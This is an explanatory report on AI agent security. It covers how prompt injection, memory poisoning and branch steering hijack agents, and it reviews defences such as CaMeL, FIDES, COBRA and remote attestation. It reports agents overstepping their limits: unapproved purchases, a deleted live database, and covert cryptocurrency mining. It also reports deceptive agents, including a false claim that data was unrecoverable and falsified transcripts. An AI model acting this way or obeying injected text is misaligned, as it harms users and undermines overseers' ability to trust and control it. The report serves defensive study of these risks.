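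The travel assistant needs all three abilities because it has to know the owner's passport number, read hotel emails and submit booking forms. Removing one is also difficult because almost any contact with the outside can carry data. Even a request to open a web page can include words from a private file. Later designs are meant to keep the three abilities but stop untrusted text from directing the agent.

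The trifecta describes only data theft. A hijacked agent can delete the owner's photographs even if it can't send anything out, and it can spend money even if it hasn't seen anything private.

### The hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it. An AI tool belonging to Binance played a smaller part in the theft than some headlines suggested.

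*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's own report. In June, an engineer on the team that looks after the company's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer that included a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. Within four minutes, they had emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, one of the currencies they stole.

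The AI tool helped the attackers get from one employee's machine to two more valuable ones, but they had entered the company by other means and used stolen credentials for the theft. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were classic ones, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and that "None of it required a model." *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) gives AI a larger role, because the engineer who fell for the June download had been trying to install an AI coding tool. That seems to overstate AI's role, since the coding tool was the bait and any popular program could have served.

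The internal tool still acted as a deputy in Hardy's sense. Binance gave it access for its engineers to use, but anyone who controlled an engineer's laptop could use that access too. Segal advises running unknown code in a disposable virtual machine, which would probably have stopped the attack through the fake coding test but not the theft of a password by other means.

By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance promised to cover all customer losses, so the company will bear them if it keeps that promise. A person whose own assistant empties their wallet may have no company to cover the loss.

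### Agents that overstep in their user's task

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs. Operator was supposed to get confirmation before any purchase, but it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. This was false, and he restored it, but he might have lost all of it if he had believed the agent.

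No outsider was involved in either case, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented them. The agents had been given the access they needed to buy and to delete, and the only safeguards were written or trained-in rules. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically. That is a containment measure, because an agent that can reach only the test database can't delete the live one, even if it misreads or ignores its instructions.

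### Agents that take computing power or accounts

An agent can also take resources for a purpose its user never intended. *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 technical report by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes such a case with an agent called ROME. During training, the agent opened a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside machine and diverted some of the graphics processors it was running on to mine cryptocurrency. Its tasks required neither. The team learned of this from the company's firewall alarms. They wrote that the mining had raised their costs but didn't say by how much.

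An AI agent with an ordinary user's cloud login could run up a bill by renting dozens of processors overnight, since cloud companies charge for them by the hour. A hard limit on the account stops the rental, which an emailed budget warning can't do because it arrives after the money is spent.

Accounts are as useful to an agent as processors, and an agent may use strangers' accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in their July 2026 attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days of that attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An account holder has little chance to react at that speed.

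### METR's count of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and adds new cases as it finds them.

| Where the incidents come from | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 |
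| Anthropic's published model reports | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits, including by "acquiring or using resources it was not meant to" (METR, 2026). Deception covers lying to users and hiding evidence. The agent did both in 25 of the 44 incidents, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user looked more closely. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion is now less reassuring, because outside researchers have since found that OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts during the July attack.

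A user can't infer from the number 44 how likely such an incident is. METR picked the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests, and it doesn't know how many ordinary tasks went well. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. The table also isn't evidence that Anthropic's models are worse than others, since a company that publishes more about its failures will have more entries. METR believes that most of the 24 published incidents happened in real use, which is probably the most useful information in the catalogue for someone deciding whether to trust an agent with an account.

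### Planted false memories

Many assistants save notes, such as "prefers aisle seats", and read them at the start of later conversations. In memory poisoning, an outsider gets the assistant to save a false note. A web page might lead the travel assistant to record that the user always books through a certain site.

An ordinary injection works only while the assistant is reading the malicious text, but a note planted in its memory remains after the owner has closed the page and deleted the conversation. The note's origin is lost, so in the next session it looks like something the owner once said, and the assistant has less reason to doubt it than to doubt a stranger's web page. If the assistant has no payment card when it reads the page, the note can still take effect later, once the assistant has one. An owner who keeps untrusted text and private data in separate sessions can still end up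 with the whole trifecta, because memory connects the sessions.

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT pass on a user's later conversations to an outsider. OpenAI closed the route he used to extract them. Businesses have since tried a milder form of the technique. In February 2026, Microsoft's security team reported finding more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies, hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The prompts were meant to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, but its findings show that ordinary companies, not just criminals, have a motive to plant memories.

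Owners can reduce the damage by reading the saved notes now and then and deleting any they don't recognise. This would be much easier if the assistant recorded where each note came from, because owners would know to be suspicious of one marked "saved while reading a hotel's website".

### How often prompt injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

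An attempt generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks the agent to summarize urgent emails. A spoofed marketing message gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline without knowing why.

These conditions favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. However, the agents had an easier task in one respect, because they had to resist attack for only one turn. The number of successful attacks also rose steadily with the number of attempts.

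Later tests give very different figures:

| Source | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% (Claude Opus 5), 5.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| The Decoder | 129 scenarios for agents that use a browser | 0% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Digital Applied | Coding tasks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% (Claude Fable 5), 2.09% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
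| *INFUSE* | 19 models | 19.6% on average |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | Five models, no added defence | 11.1% to 23.2% |

The low figures come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which The Decoder and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) summarise. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of models. *INFUSE* (2026) includes small and old ones, such as GPT-4o-mini at 33.8%. The best performer in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. The kind of attack also matters. *Beyond Instruction Override* tests text that tampers with the user's task, which may be harder to spot than text that tells the agent to do a different task.

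Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated Gray Swan test in which an attacking model called Shade inserts malicious text into 85 recorded agent sessions. Shade learned its methods by attacking Claude models, so other companies' models may look safer than they are. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only one developer had published attack success rates across a range of 1 to 200 attempts, with safeguards on and off.

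Asking the model to be careful makes little difference. *Beyond Instruction Override* tested a defence that marks untrusted text in the prompt so that the model can tell it from instructions. The attack success rate fell from 11.1% to 8.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but went from 17.4% to 17.5% against Kimi K2.5. User approval is not dependable either. In one product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, outsiders could include instructions that the agent read but the person reviewing the request could not see. The product's developers had assumed that a user who started the agent consented to everything it then did.

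An attack that fails can still hurt the user by disrupting the task they gave the AI. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted attacks better than most models, with 8.4% succeeding, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when malicious text was present.

The leading models are clearly improving, and the best evidence is Opus 5's zero successful attacks in the browser test. But the test's 129 scenarios are too few to distinguish a rate of zero from one in a thousand, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

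### Small chances over many tasks

A one-in-a-thousand chance of compromise per task adds up to a large risk when people use agents many times a day. If the chance of compromise in each task is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and n at 1,000, that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.368, or about 63%. An owner who gives the travel assistant ten tasks a day reaches 1,000 tasks in just over three months.

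| Number of tasks | 0.1% chance per task | 0.01% chance per task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The benchmarks measure how often an attack works, not how often an agent encounters one, so they don't give p directly. If one task in twenty involved malicious text, and one such text in fifty worked, p would be 1/20 × 1/50 = 0.1%. It would be far lower for an assistant that reads only the owner's calendar, and might be higher for one that reads strangers' web pages all day.

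Real tasks aren't fully independent either. A malicious review that fools the assistant on Monday will probably fool it again on Tuesday. Compromises therefore cluster, so fewer owners suffer any, but those affected suffer several. The average stays at n × p, which here is one compromise per 1,000 tasks.

A better model lowers p. As the table shows, making the agent ten times safer lets the owner give it ten times as many tasks for the same risk, and heavy use can eat that up. A spending cap leaves p alone and reduces the loss instead. Suppose a hijacker always spends as much as possible, and the owner stops each compromise before the cap resets:

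| Payment method | Chance of at least one compromise in 1,000 tasks | Most that one compromise can cost | Average loss over 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card with a $5,000 limit | 63% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Card with a $200 monthly cap | 63% | $200 | $200 |
| Prepaid card holding $50 | 63% | $50 | $50 |

The bank has to enforce the cap on an AI system's spending, and the cap has to cover total spending. With only a $200 limit per purchase, the system could still spend $5,000 in 25 purchases.

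A bank may refund a fraudulent payment, but a data leak can't be undone, so the owner has to limit which data the assistant can open. If the assistant has its own mailbox and the owner forwards only booking emails to it, someone who hijacks the assistant can steal an itinerary but not ten years of letters from the doctor.

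## Rules that keep untrusted text from directing an agent

A spending cap limits what a hijacked assistant can cost its owner, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking. To prevent it, developers can try to recognise malicious text, or enforce rules that hold even when the text fools the model.

### Filters against a persistent attacker

A filter can scan incoming text for hidden instructions, and training can make a model more likely to ignore them. If the two together stop 99% of attacks, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an outsider who sends 300 different versions has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that at least one works. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each failure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which such adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

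Lists of forbidden commands can also be bypassed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which a language model proposed ways around them and each one was tested in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had a gap, depending on the kind of bypass.

Dongol points out that tests on known attacks can't show that no attack will succeed. A rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, like a bank's card limit, can block a whole class of actions if the software works and the rule is right.

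Such rules are hard to apply to most agents because the agents mix commands with strangers' text in one conversation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) calls this mixing the root vulnerability. All four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues tested work this way.

### Noninterference

The strictest requirement is noninterference, an idea that goes back to a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer. For an agent, it means that changing the untrusted input must not change the protected actions. Let t be the trusted input, such as the owner's request, and let u and u′ be any two untrusted inputs, such as two different emails. If A is the list of protected actions the agent takes, noninterference requires

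A(t, u) = A(t, u′).

If payments are protected, the assistant must make exactly the same payments whether the hotel's email is honest, forged or empty. Similarly, if private data must stay secret, changing it must not change anything an outsider can observe.

Few useful agents can meet either requirement. An assistant that pays whatever deposit a hotel requests by email has to let that email affect the amount. Dongol's example is an assistant that answers meeting requests with its owner's free times. Its replies depend on private data, so it violates noninterference even when it works as intended.

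Dongol proposes a looser standard, relative security, which compares the agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted text. A leak counts against the agent only if outsiders could not have obtained the same information from the copy. For example, an agent that sends its user's calendar because a stranger's email told it to still meets the standard, because the copy would have revealed the same information in response to an ordinary meeting request. The agent would fail if it also sent a password-reset code.

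Dongol proved that a simple rule is secure by this standard. When the agent first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could use. The computer-checked proof assumes that each injected instruction leads to a single action and that outsiders can't time the agent's messages. Removing the tools any later is unsafe, because an agent that reads the email and then a secret could send the secret before losing its ability to send. The rule also limits what the agent can do, since the assistant could no longer pay the deposit after reading the hotel's email.

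### Two labels on every piece of data

Information-flow control blocks fewer actions because it looks at which data each one depends on. Software outside the model labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as private or public. When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- public + private = private

A summary that draws on a stranger's web page and the owner's diary is therefore both untrusted and private. A more precise labeling scheme replaces "private" with a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Caro may read one document, and Ben, Caro and Dev may read another, only Ben and Caro, who are on both lists, may read a text made from both.

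Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use these labels in two rules. The first is that an agent may take an important action, such as making a payment, only if the decision and the details that matter are trusted. This can stop a forged payment even when it reveals nothing private. The second rule is that the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it, which limits leaks even when untrusted text has influenced the agent.

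This falls short of noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive in practice. Their labels stay attached to data when the agent copies or summarises it, but an outsider may still learn something by seeing which actions the agent takes. If the assistant emails a clinic only when the diary mentions an illness, an outsider who sees that an email was sent can infer the illness, whatever the email contains.

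Labels also spread quickly. Once an ordinary agent reads one untrusted email, its whole conversation is labeled untrusted and it can no longer take important actions. In tests by Costa and colleagues, adding the rules to an ordinary agent cut the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the process, which runs as follows:

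1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. From these alone, it writes a short program that sets out which actions to take and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches emails and files, and records where each value came from and what it depends on.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an amount, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model can answer questions but can't call tools.
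4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the origins of its details against the rules, and blocks the action if they don't comply.

An email can't add an action to the program, because the planning model finished writing it before the interpreter opened the email. The email can still affect the details of planned actions, so the check in step 4 is needed.

### A forged hotel email

Suppose the owner tells the travel assistant, "Pay the deposit my hotel asks for in today's email." The email is forged. It tells the assistant to forward the owner's booking to an outside address and claims that the hotel has a new bank account. Assume that the email completely fools the quarantined model.

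By then the planning model has written three steps: find the email, extract the amount and the account number, and pay. The owner's rules allow the amount to come from an email if it is no more than $200, but the payee has to come from the owner or the owner's saved payees.

| Data | Trust label | Permitted readers | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | Trusted | Owner | Runs the plan made from it |
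| Forged email | Untrusted | Owner and sender | Gives it only to the quarantined model |
| Booking | Trusted | Owner and hotel | Doesn't forward it, because the plan has no such step |
| New account number from the email | Untrusted | Owner and sender | Blocks the payment, because the payee must be trusted |
| $120 deposit from the email | Untrusted | Owner and sender | Accepts it, because it is under $200 |
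| Hotel's saved account number | Trusted | Owner | Would allow a payment to it |

The fixed plan is enough to stop the forwarding. If the owner had asked the assistant to send the booking to whatever address the email gave, the plan would have included that step, but the privacy rule would have blocked it because the outsider is not a permitted reader of the booking. The fixed plan doesn't stop the changed payee, because paying was part of the plan. Only the label on the account number shows that something is wrong.

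### FIDES and PRUDENTIA

CaMeL's planning model has to anticipate everything the task might need. It can't do that for a request such as "deal with my to-do list", because the actions depend on what the list contains.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one action at a time. It hides untrusted text from the planning model and shows only a name for it, such as "email 1". The planning model can pass that name to a tool, ask a quarantined model about the text, or read the text itself. If it reads the text, FIDES treats its conversation as untrusted and restricts what the model can do. A rule may let the planning model act on a yes-or-no answer about the text, because an answer that short can't contain an instruction, but the answer may still be false.

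The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Of the planted attacks, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed with the model GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
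|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Many of the banking tasks failed by design. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the labels don't distinguish this from an injection. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of stored texts. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models date from 2024, so a current one would probably fail fewer tasks.

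Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that this comparison makes the ordinary agent look better than it is, because in practice products such as GitHub Copilot take up the user's time with requests to approve important actions. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the planning model the rules, so that the model can look for a plan that complies. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so if an email contains ten chores, the user answers one request instead of ten.

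With the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked before every important action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

### Isolation between apps and between agents

An assistant often works with other companies' apps, and a malicious restaurant app could try to get a banking app's data through the assistant. IsolateGPT keeps such apps apart, much as a phone does, and lets them interact only through defined interfaces that require permission. According to Rashidi, its overhead was under 30% for most of the queries its developers tested.

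The messages that pass through those interfaces need labels too. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the data from a database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction. A coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

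Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and carries labels from one agent to the next. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL.

### Limits on a browser agent's web requests

A system can enforce a rule about whom an agent may pay only if the action it checks identifies the payee. A browser agent acts by clicking points on a screen, and the same click may open a preview or send money. ceLLMate therefore checks the web requests that clicks produce, because a change to an online account has to reach the website's server through a web request.

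Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. The planning model has to prepare for whatever might appear on the screen, so the average plan was 213 lines long, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. The adapted system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on a benchmark of computer tasks. It was also vulnerable to what they call branch steering, in which an outsider can't add a step to the plan but can trick the agent into taking a harmful path that the plan allows. If the plan is to close any cookie notice, for example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can lead the agent to a malicious site.

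*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a system that sets limits for each path through an agent's plan before the agent sees any web page, then checks outgoing requests with a modified version of ceLLMate. If the user has approved a description of what the website's requests do, COBRA can check individual fields, such as the payee. Otherwise it can check only which site a request goes to. Of 74 test attacks, 90.5% succeeded against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against an adapted version of CaMeL. COBRA stopped all 74, along with 125 others that the other two systems couldn't run.

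| System | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each of several agents | 12.9%, then 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks completed (13.4 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5) |
| multi-CaMeL | 12.9%, then 0% | A further 3.2 points (0.85 with those two models) |
| PRUDENTIA, in a browser test | 14.6% to 61.1%, then 0% | No fewer tasks completed, and a similar number of steps |
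| COBRA | 90.5%, then 0% | 3% of performance on harmless tasks |

Each system's developers reported their own results, and the benchmarks differ, so the table can't rank the systems. The tasks in the PRUDENTIA row were also unusually easy for that system, because posting a comment or an upvote doesn't require the agent to read untrusted text. The table also leaves out the extra computing these systems need. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) estimate that dividing the work between two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

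For the newest models, the number of tasks lost to CaMeL is easier to measure than the protection it adds. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent test even without CaMeL, so on that evidence its users would lose completed tasks and gain no protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the attacks may have been too weak, since large competitions have produced successful attacks on every leading model. Whether the protection is worth the lost tasks therefore depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

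Results are less encouraging for agents that type commands into a computer. *INFUSE* reports that a simplified, CaMeL-style check on commands hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. Progent, which gives an agent only the tool access its task requires, cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The tests used adaptations of both systems rather than the full versions, but a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, which probably makes it harder to write a rule that separates useful commands from harmful ones.

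### Actions that can be undone

When a rule lets a harmful action through, the owner may still be able to reverse it. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a sandbox that saves only the changes since the last saved state, so saving and restoring take a few milliseconds. Another design groups an agent's actions into units that either finish completely or have no effect, and it restored the earlier state every time in its developers' tests. The YoloFS file system holds back an agent's changes so that someone can correct them.

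Any of these could save photographs that the assistant deletes by mistake, but none can recall an email or a payment, because those take effect on computers the sandbox doesn't control. The nearest substitute is a delay, such as holding emails for ten minutes and payments until the next morning, so that the owner has time to cancel them.

### Errors and attacks that the rules allow

Every enforcement system in Rashidi's survey relies on its rules being free of mistakes. For instance, a list of approved payees limits who can receive money, but *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) points out that it doesn't stop an injection from making the agent pay an approved biller twice. To prevent that, the owner would also need a limit on the number or total of payments, which COBRA doesn't enforce across separate requests.

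Labels can also be wrong. An owner might easily label a calendar as a trusted source when it accepts invitations from strangers. The software that tracks labels can also make errors. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes leaves a value marked as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

Even with perfect labels, a permitted answer can be false. An attacker can use an email to instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, so that the owner misses a deadline. The forged hotel email could have raised the deposit from $120 to $200 without breaking a rule. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents a system that tracks the origin of each detail in an action, but the paper explicitly excludes from its scope harmful text inside a field that is allowed to contain untrusted text. An owner can avoid this problem by requiring trusted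 content everywhere, but then the assistant can't forward or summarise anything a stranger wrote.

An agent can also misuse its permissions without any outside influence. When Operator bought the eggs, it was acting on its user's request, so a rule that checks only for untrusted data would have allowed the purchase. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Rashidi found no access-control system that addressed the problem.

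Most of these systems ask the user for approval when a rule blocks something, and people who see many requests may start approving them without reading. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, but their experiments don't measure it. They assume that a person would review each request and refuse the malicious ones, so the zeros in the table don't apply to users who approve everything.

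Better approval requests help, partly because their wording determines what the user has agreed to. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves an email reply, but the approval covers the next use of the email tool, whatever it sends. An injected instruction makes the agent email private data first, which uses up the approval, so the real reply is never sent. If the approval covers only the exact message the user approved, the injected email fails.

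Asking the user less often reduces fatigue but makes each mistake more serious. When a PRUDENTIA user vouches for a document, everything in it becomes trusted. If the owner vouches for the forged hotel email, the new account number loses its untrusted label and the payment goes through.

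## How a user can check that the safeguards are running

A user whose AI assistant runs on a company's servers sees only its replies, which could look the same even if the rules that block forged payments were no longer running. The company might have removed the rules to save money, or an engineer might have accidentally broken them in an update. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a new version of an AI service can start recording sensitive data by accident, with no way for outside researchers to notice.

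A company's own description of its service is weak evidence. Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model's training and test results, but nothing cryptographically ties the card to the model that a service runs (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, *AI Identity*, 2026).

Suppose the travel company advertises a program that caps its assistant's spending at $200 a month. The owner is being asked to believe three different things:

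| Claim | How it could be false | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The capping program is running | The company left it out or altered it | Remote attestation |
| The program keeps spending under $200 | It has a bug | Tests, audits or a formal proof |
| The cap protects the owner | The harm is a leaked passport scan, which costs nothing to send | Judgement about which harms matter |

### How remote attestation works

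Remote attestation is a signed hardware statement of which software a distant machine loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, such as the confidential virtual machines that Airlock uses. Combined with the checks that Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sets out, the process would run like this for the capping program:

1. **Measurement.** When the server loads the program, the hardware computes a hash of its code. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
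2. **Challenge.** The owner's phone sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
3. **Signature.** The hardware signs the fingerprint and the random number together, using a key that the company can't read. Certificates link that key to the chip's manufacturer.
4. **Comparison.** The phone verifies the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprint with the published value for the capping program.

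The random number stops the company from replaying a statement it saved before it removed the program. The user also needs the published fingerprint, because a valid signature on an unknown fingerprint shows only that some program is running. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can compute the right fingerprint themselves.

The fingerprint describes the program as the server loaded it, so it doesn't change if an intruder later exploits a bug and takes the program over. Attestation shows that the approved software handled the request but, as Bicakci stresses, it doesn't certify that a model made a good decision.

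### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to agents. A guardrail is a program that inspects an agent's inputs and outputs and blocks any that break its rules. Developers want to keep their agents' instructions secret, while users want evidence that the guardrail ran. The design satisfies both by putting the guardrail in a public "wrapper" program that handles everything the agent reads, writes and does. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent into it.

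For each reply, the hardware signs a document with two main parts. One is the wrapper's fingerprint. The other is

d = Hash(x, r),

where x is the user's request and r is the reply. If the developer changes a word of the reply afterwards, the user's own calculation of d will no longer match.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. They tested it by altering the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the reply in another 100, and verification caught every change. This confirms that the implementation works, though none of the changes was a serious attempt to defeat it.

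The protection slowed the agents down noticeably:

| Step | Ordinary server | Protected server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for unsafe content | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the reply in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Checking facts | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Writing the reply in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues report an average delay of 34%, which fits the first two rows, but the average of all four is 30%. Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The price rose much more than the delay. The protected server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, or about $138 instead of $7.50 for 30 days. The developer has to rent a larger machine because the whole guardrail, including its own Linux kernel, must fit in the server's memory.

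Jin and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof of safety. The guardrail for unsafe content caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, so 46% could have reached users with a valid proof. The fact checker caught 81% of false answers but also rejected 39% of true ones. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test wordings on a private copy until one gets through. A financial news agent could then show a genuine proof alongside false advice.

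The private agent is another weak point, because the hardware doesn't measure it. If it can run commands inside the protected area, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting developers to text instructions, so that users can inspect all the code that runs.

Users also have to trust Amazon, which measures the wrapper and guards the signing keys, and any outside service the wrapper contacts. In these experiments, one such service ran the unsafe-content model, so the signed document covered the wrapper but not that model.

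The team's demonstration on Telegram, a messaging service, signs the reply without the question, so the signed document alone can't show what the reply was answering. In the sample conversation, the agent also writes that the hardware has verified its answer, but any chatbot could write that. Only the signed document is evidence, and the user has to check it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Few people will compare software fingerprints by hand, so Apple made its devices do it. Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for the model on a phone or laptop. The device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in a public log can read it. Checking before sending protects users better than checking afterwards, because unlisted software never receives the request in readable form.

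Apple can add releases to the log but can't remove one without leaving evidence. Apple promises to publish each release's software within 90 days of listing it, or sooner if the related updates come out first. A harmful version could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders examined it, but Apple couldn't later deny having approved it. Researchers can run a simulated server on a Mac and earn rewards for important findings. They must study much of the software in compiled form because Apple publishes only some of the source code.

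The servers have no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging, and they delete the user's data after replying. Another company's relay hides the device's network address, and the system that distributes requests has no information that identifies the sender. Someone who took over a single server would get a random sample of requests and couldn't pick out one person's.

Users still depend heavily on Apple, which designs the chips, runs the service and writes the phone software that does the checking. An outside observer monitors the hardware inspections, which reduces this dependence a little. The system protects only privacy. It hides requests from Apple's staff but doesn't check whether the answers are honest, so it wouldn't stop a travel assistant from steering its user to a more expensive hotel.

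The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists similar services elsewhere, including a preview from Microsoft and commercial products from smaller providers such as Tinfoil, Venice and NEAR AI Cloud. On Nvidia's AI chips, the protection adds under 7% to the computation needed to run a model with 8 billion parameters, and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. The extra computation is therefore no longer a strong excuse for a company that runs large models to leave the protection out, though it may still matter to a hobbyist with one small server.

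### Cryptographic proofs of a model's output

A user who doesn't want to trust a chip can, in principle, rely on a zero-knowledge proof instead. The company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to its model's weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that running those weights on the user's request produces that answer. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

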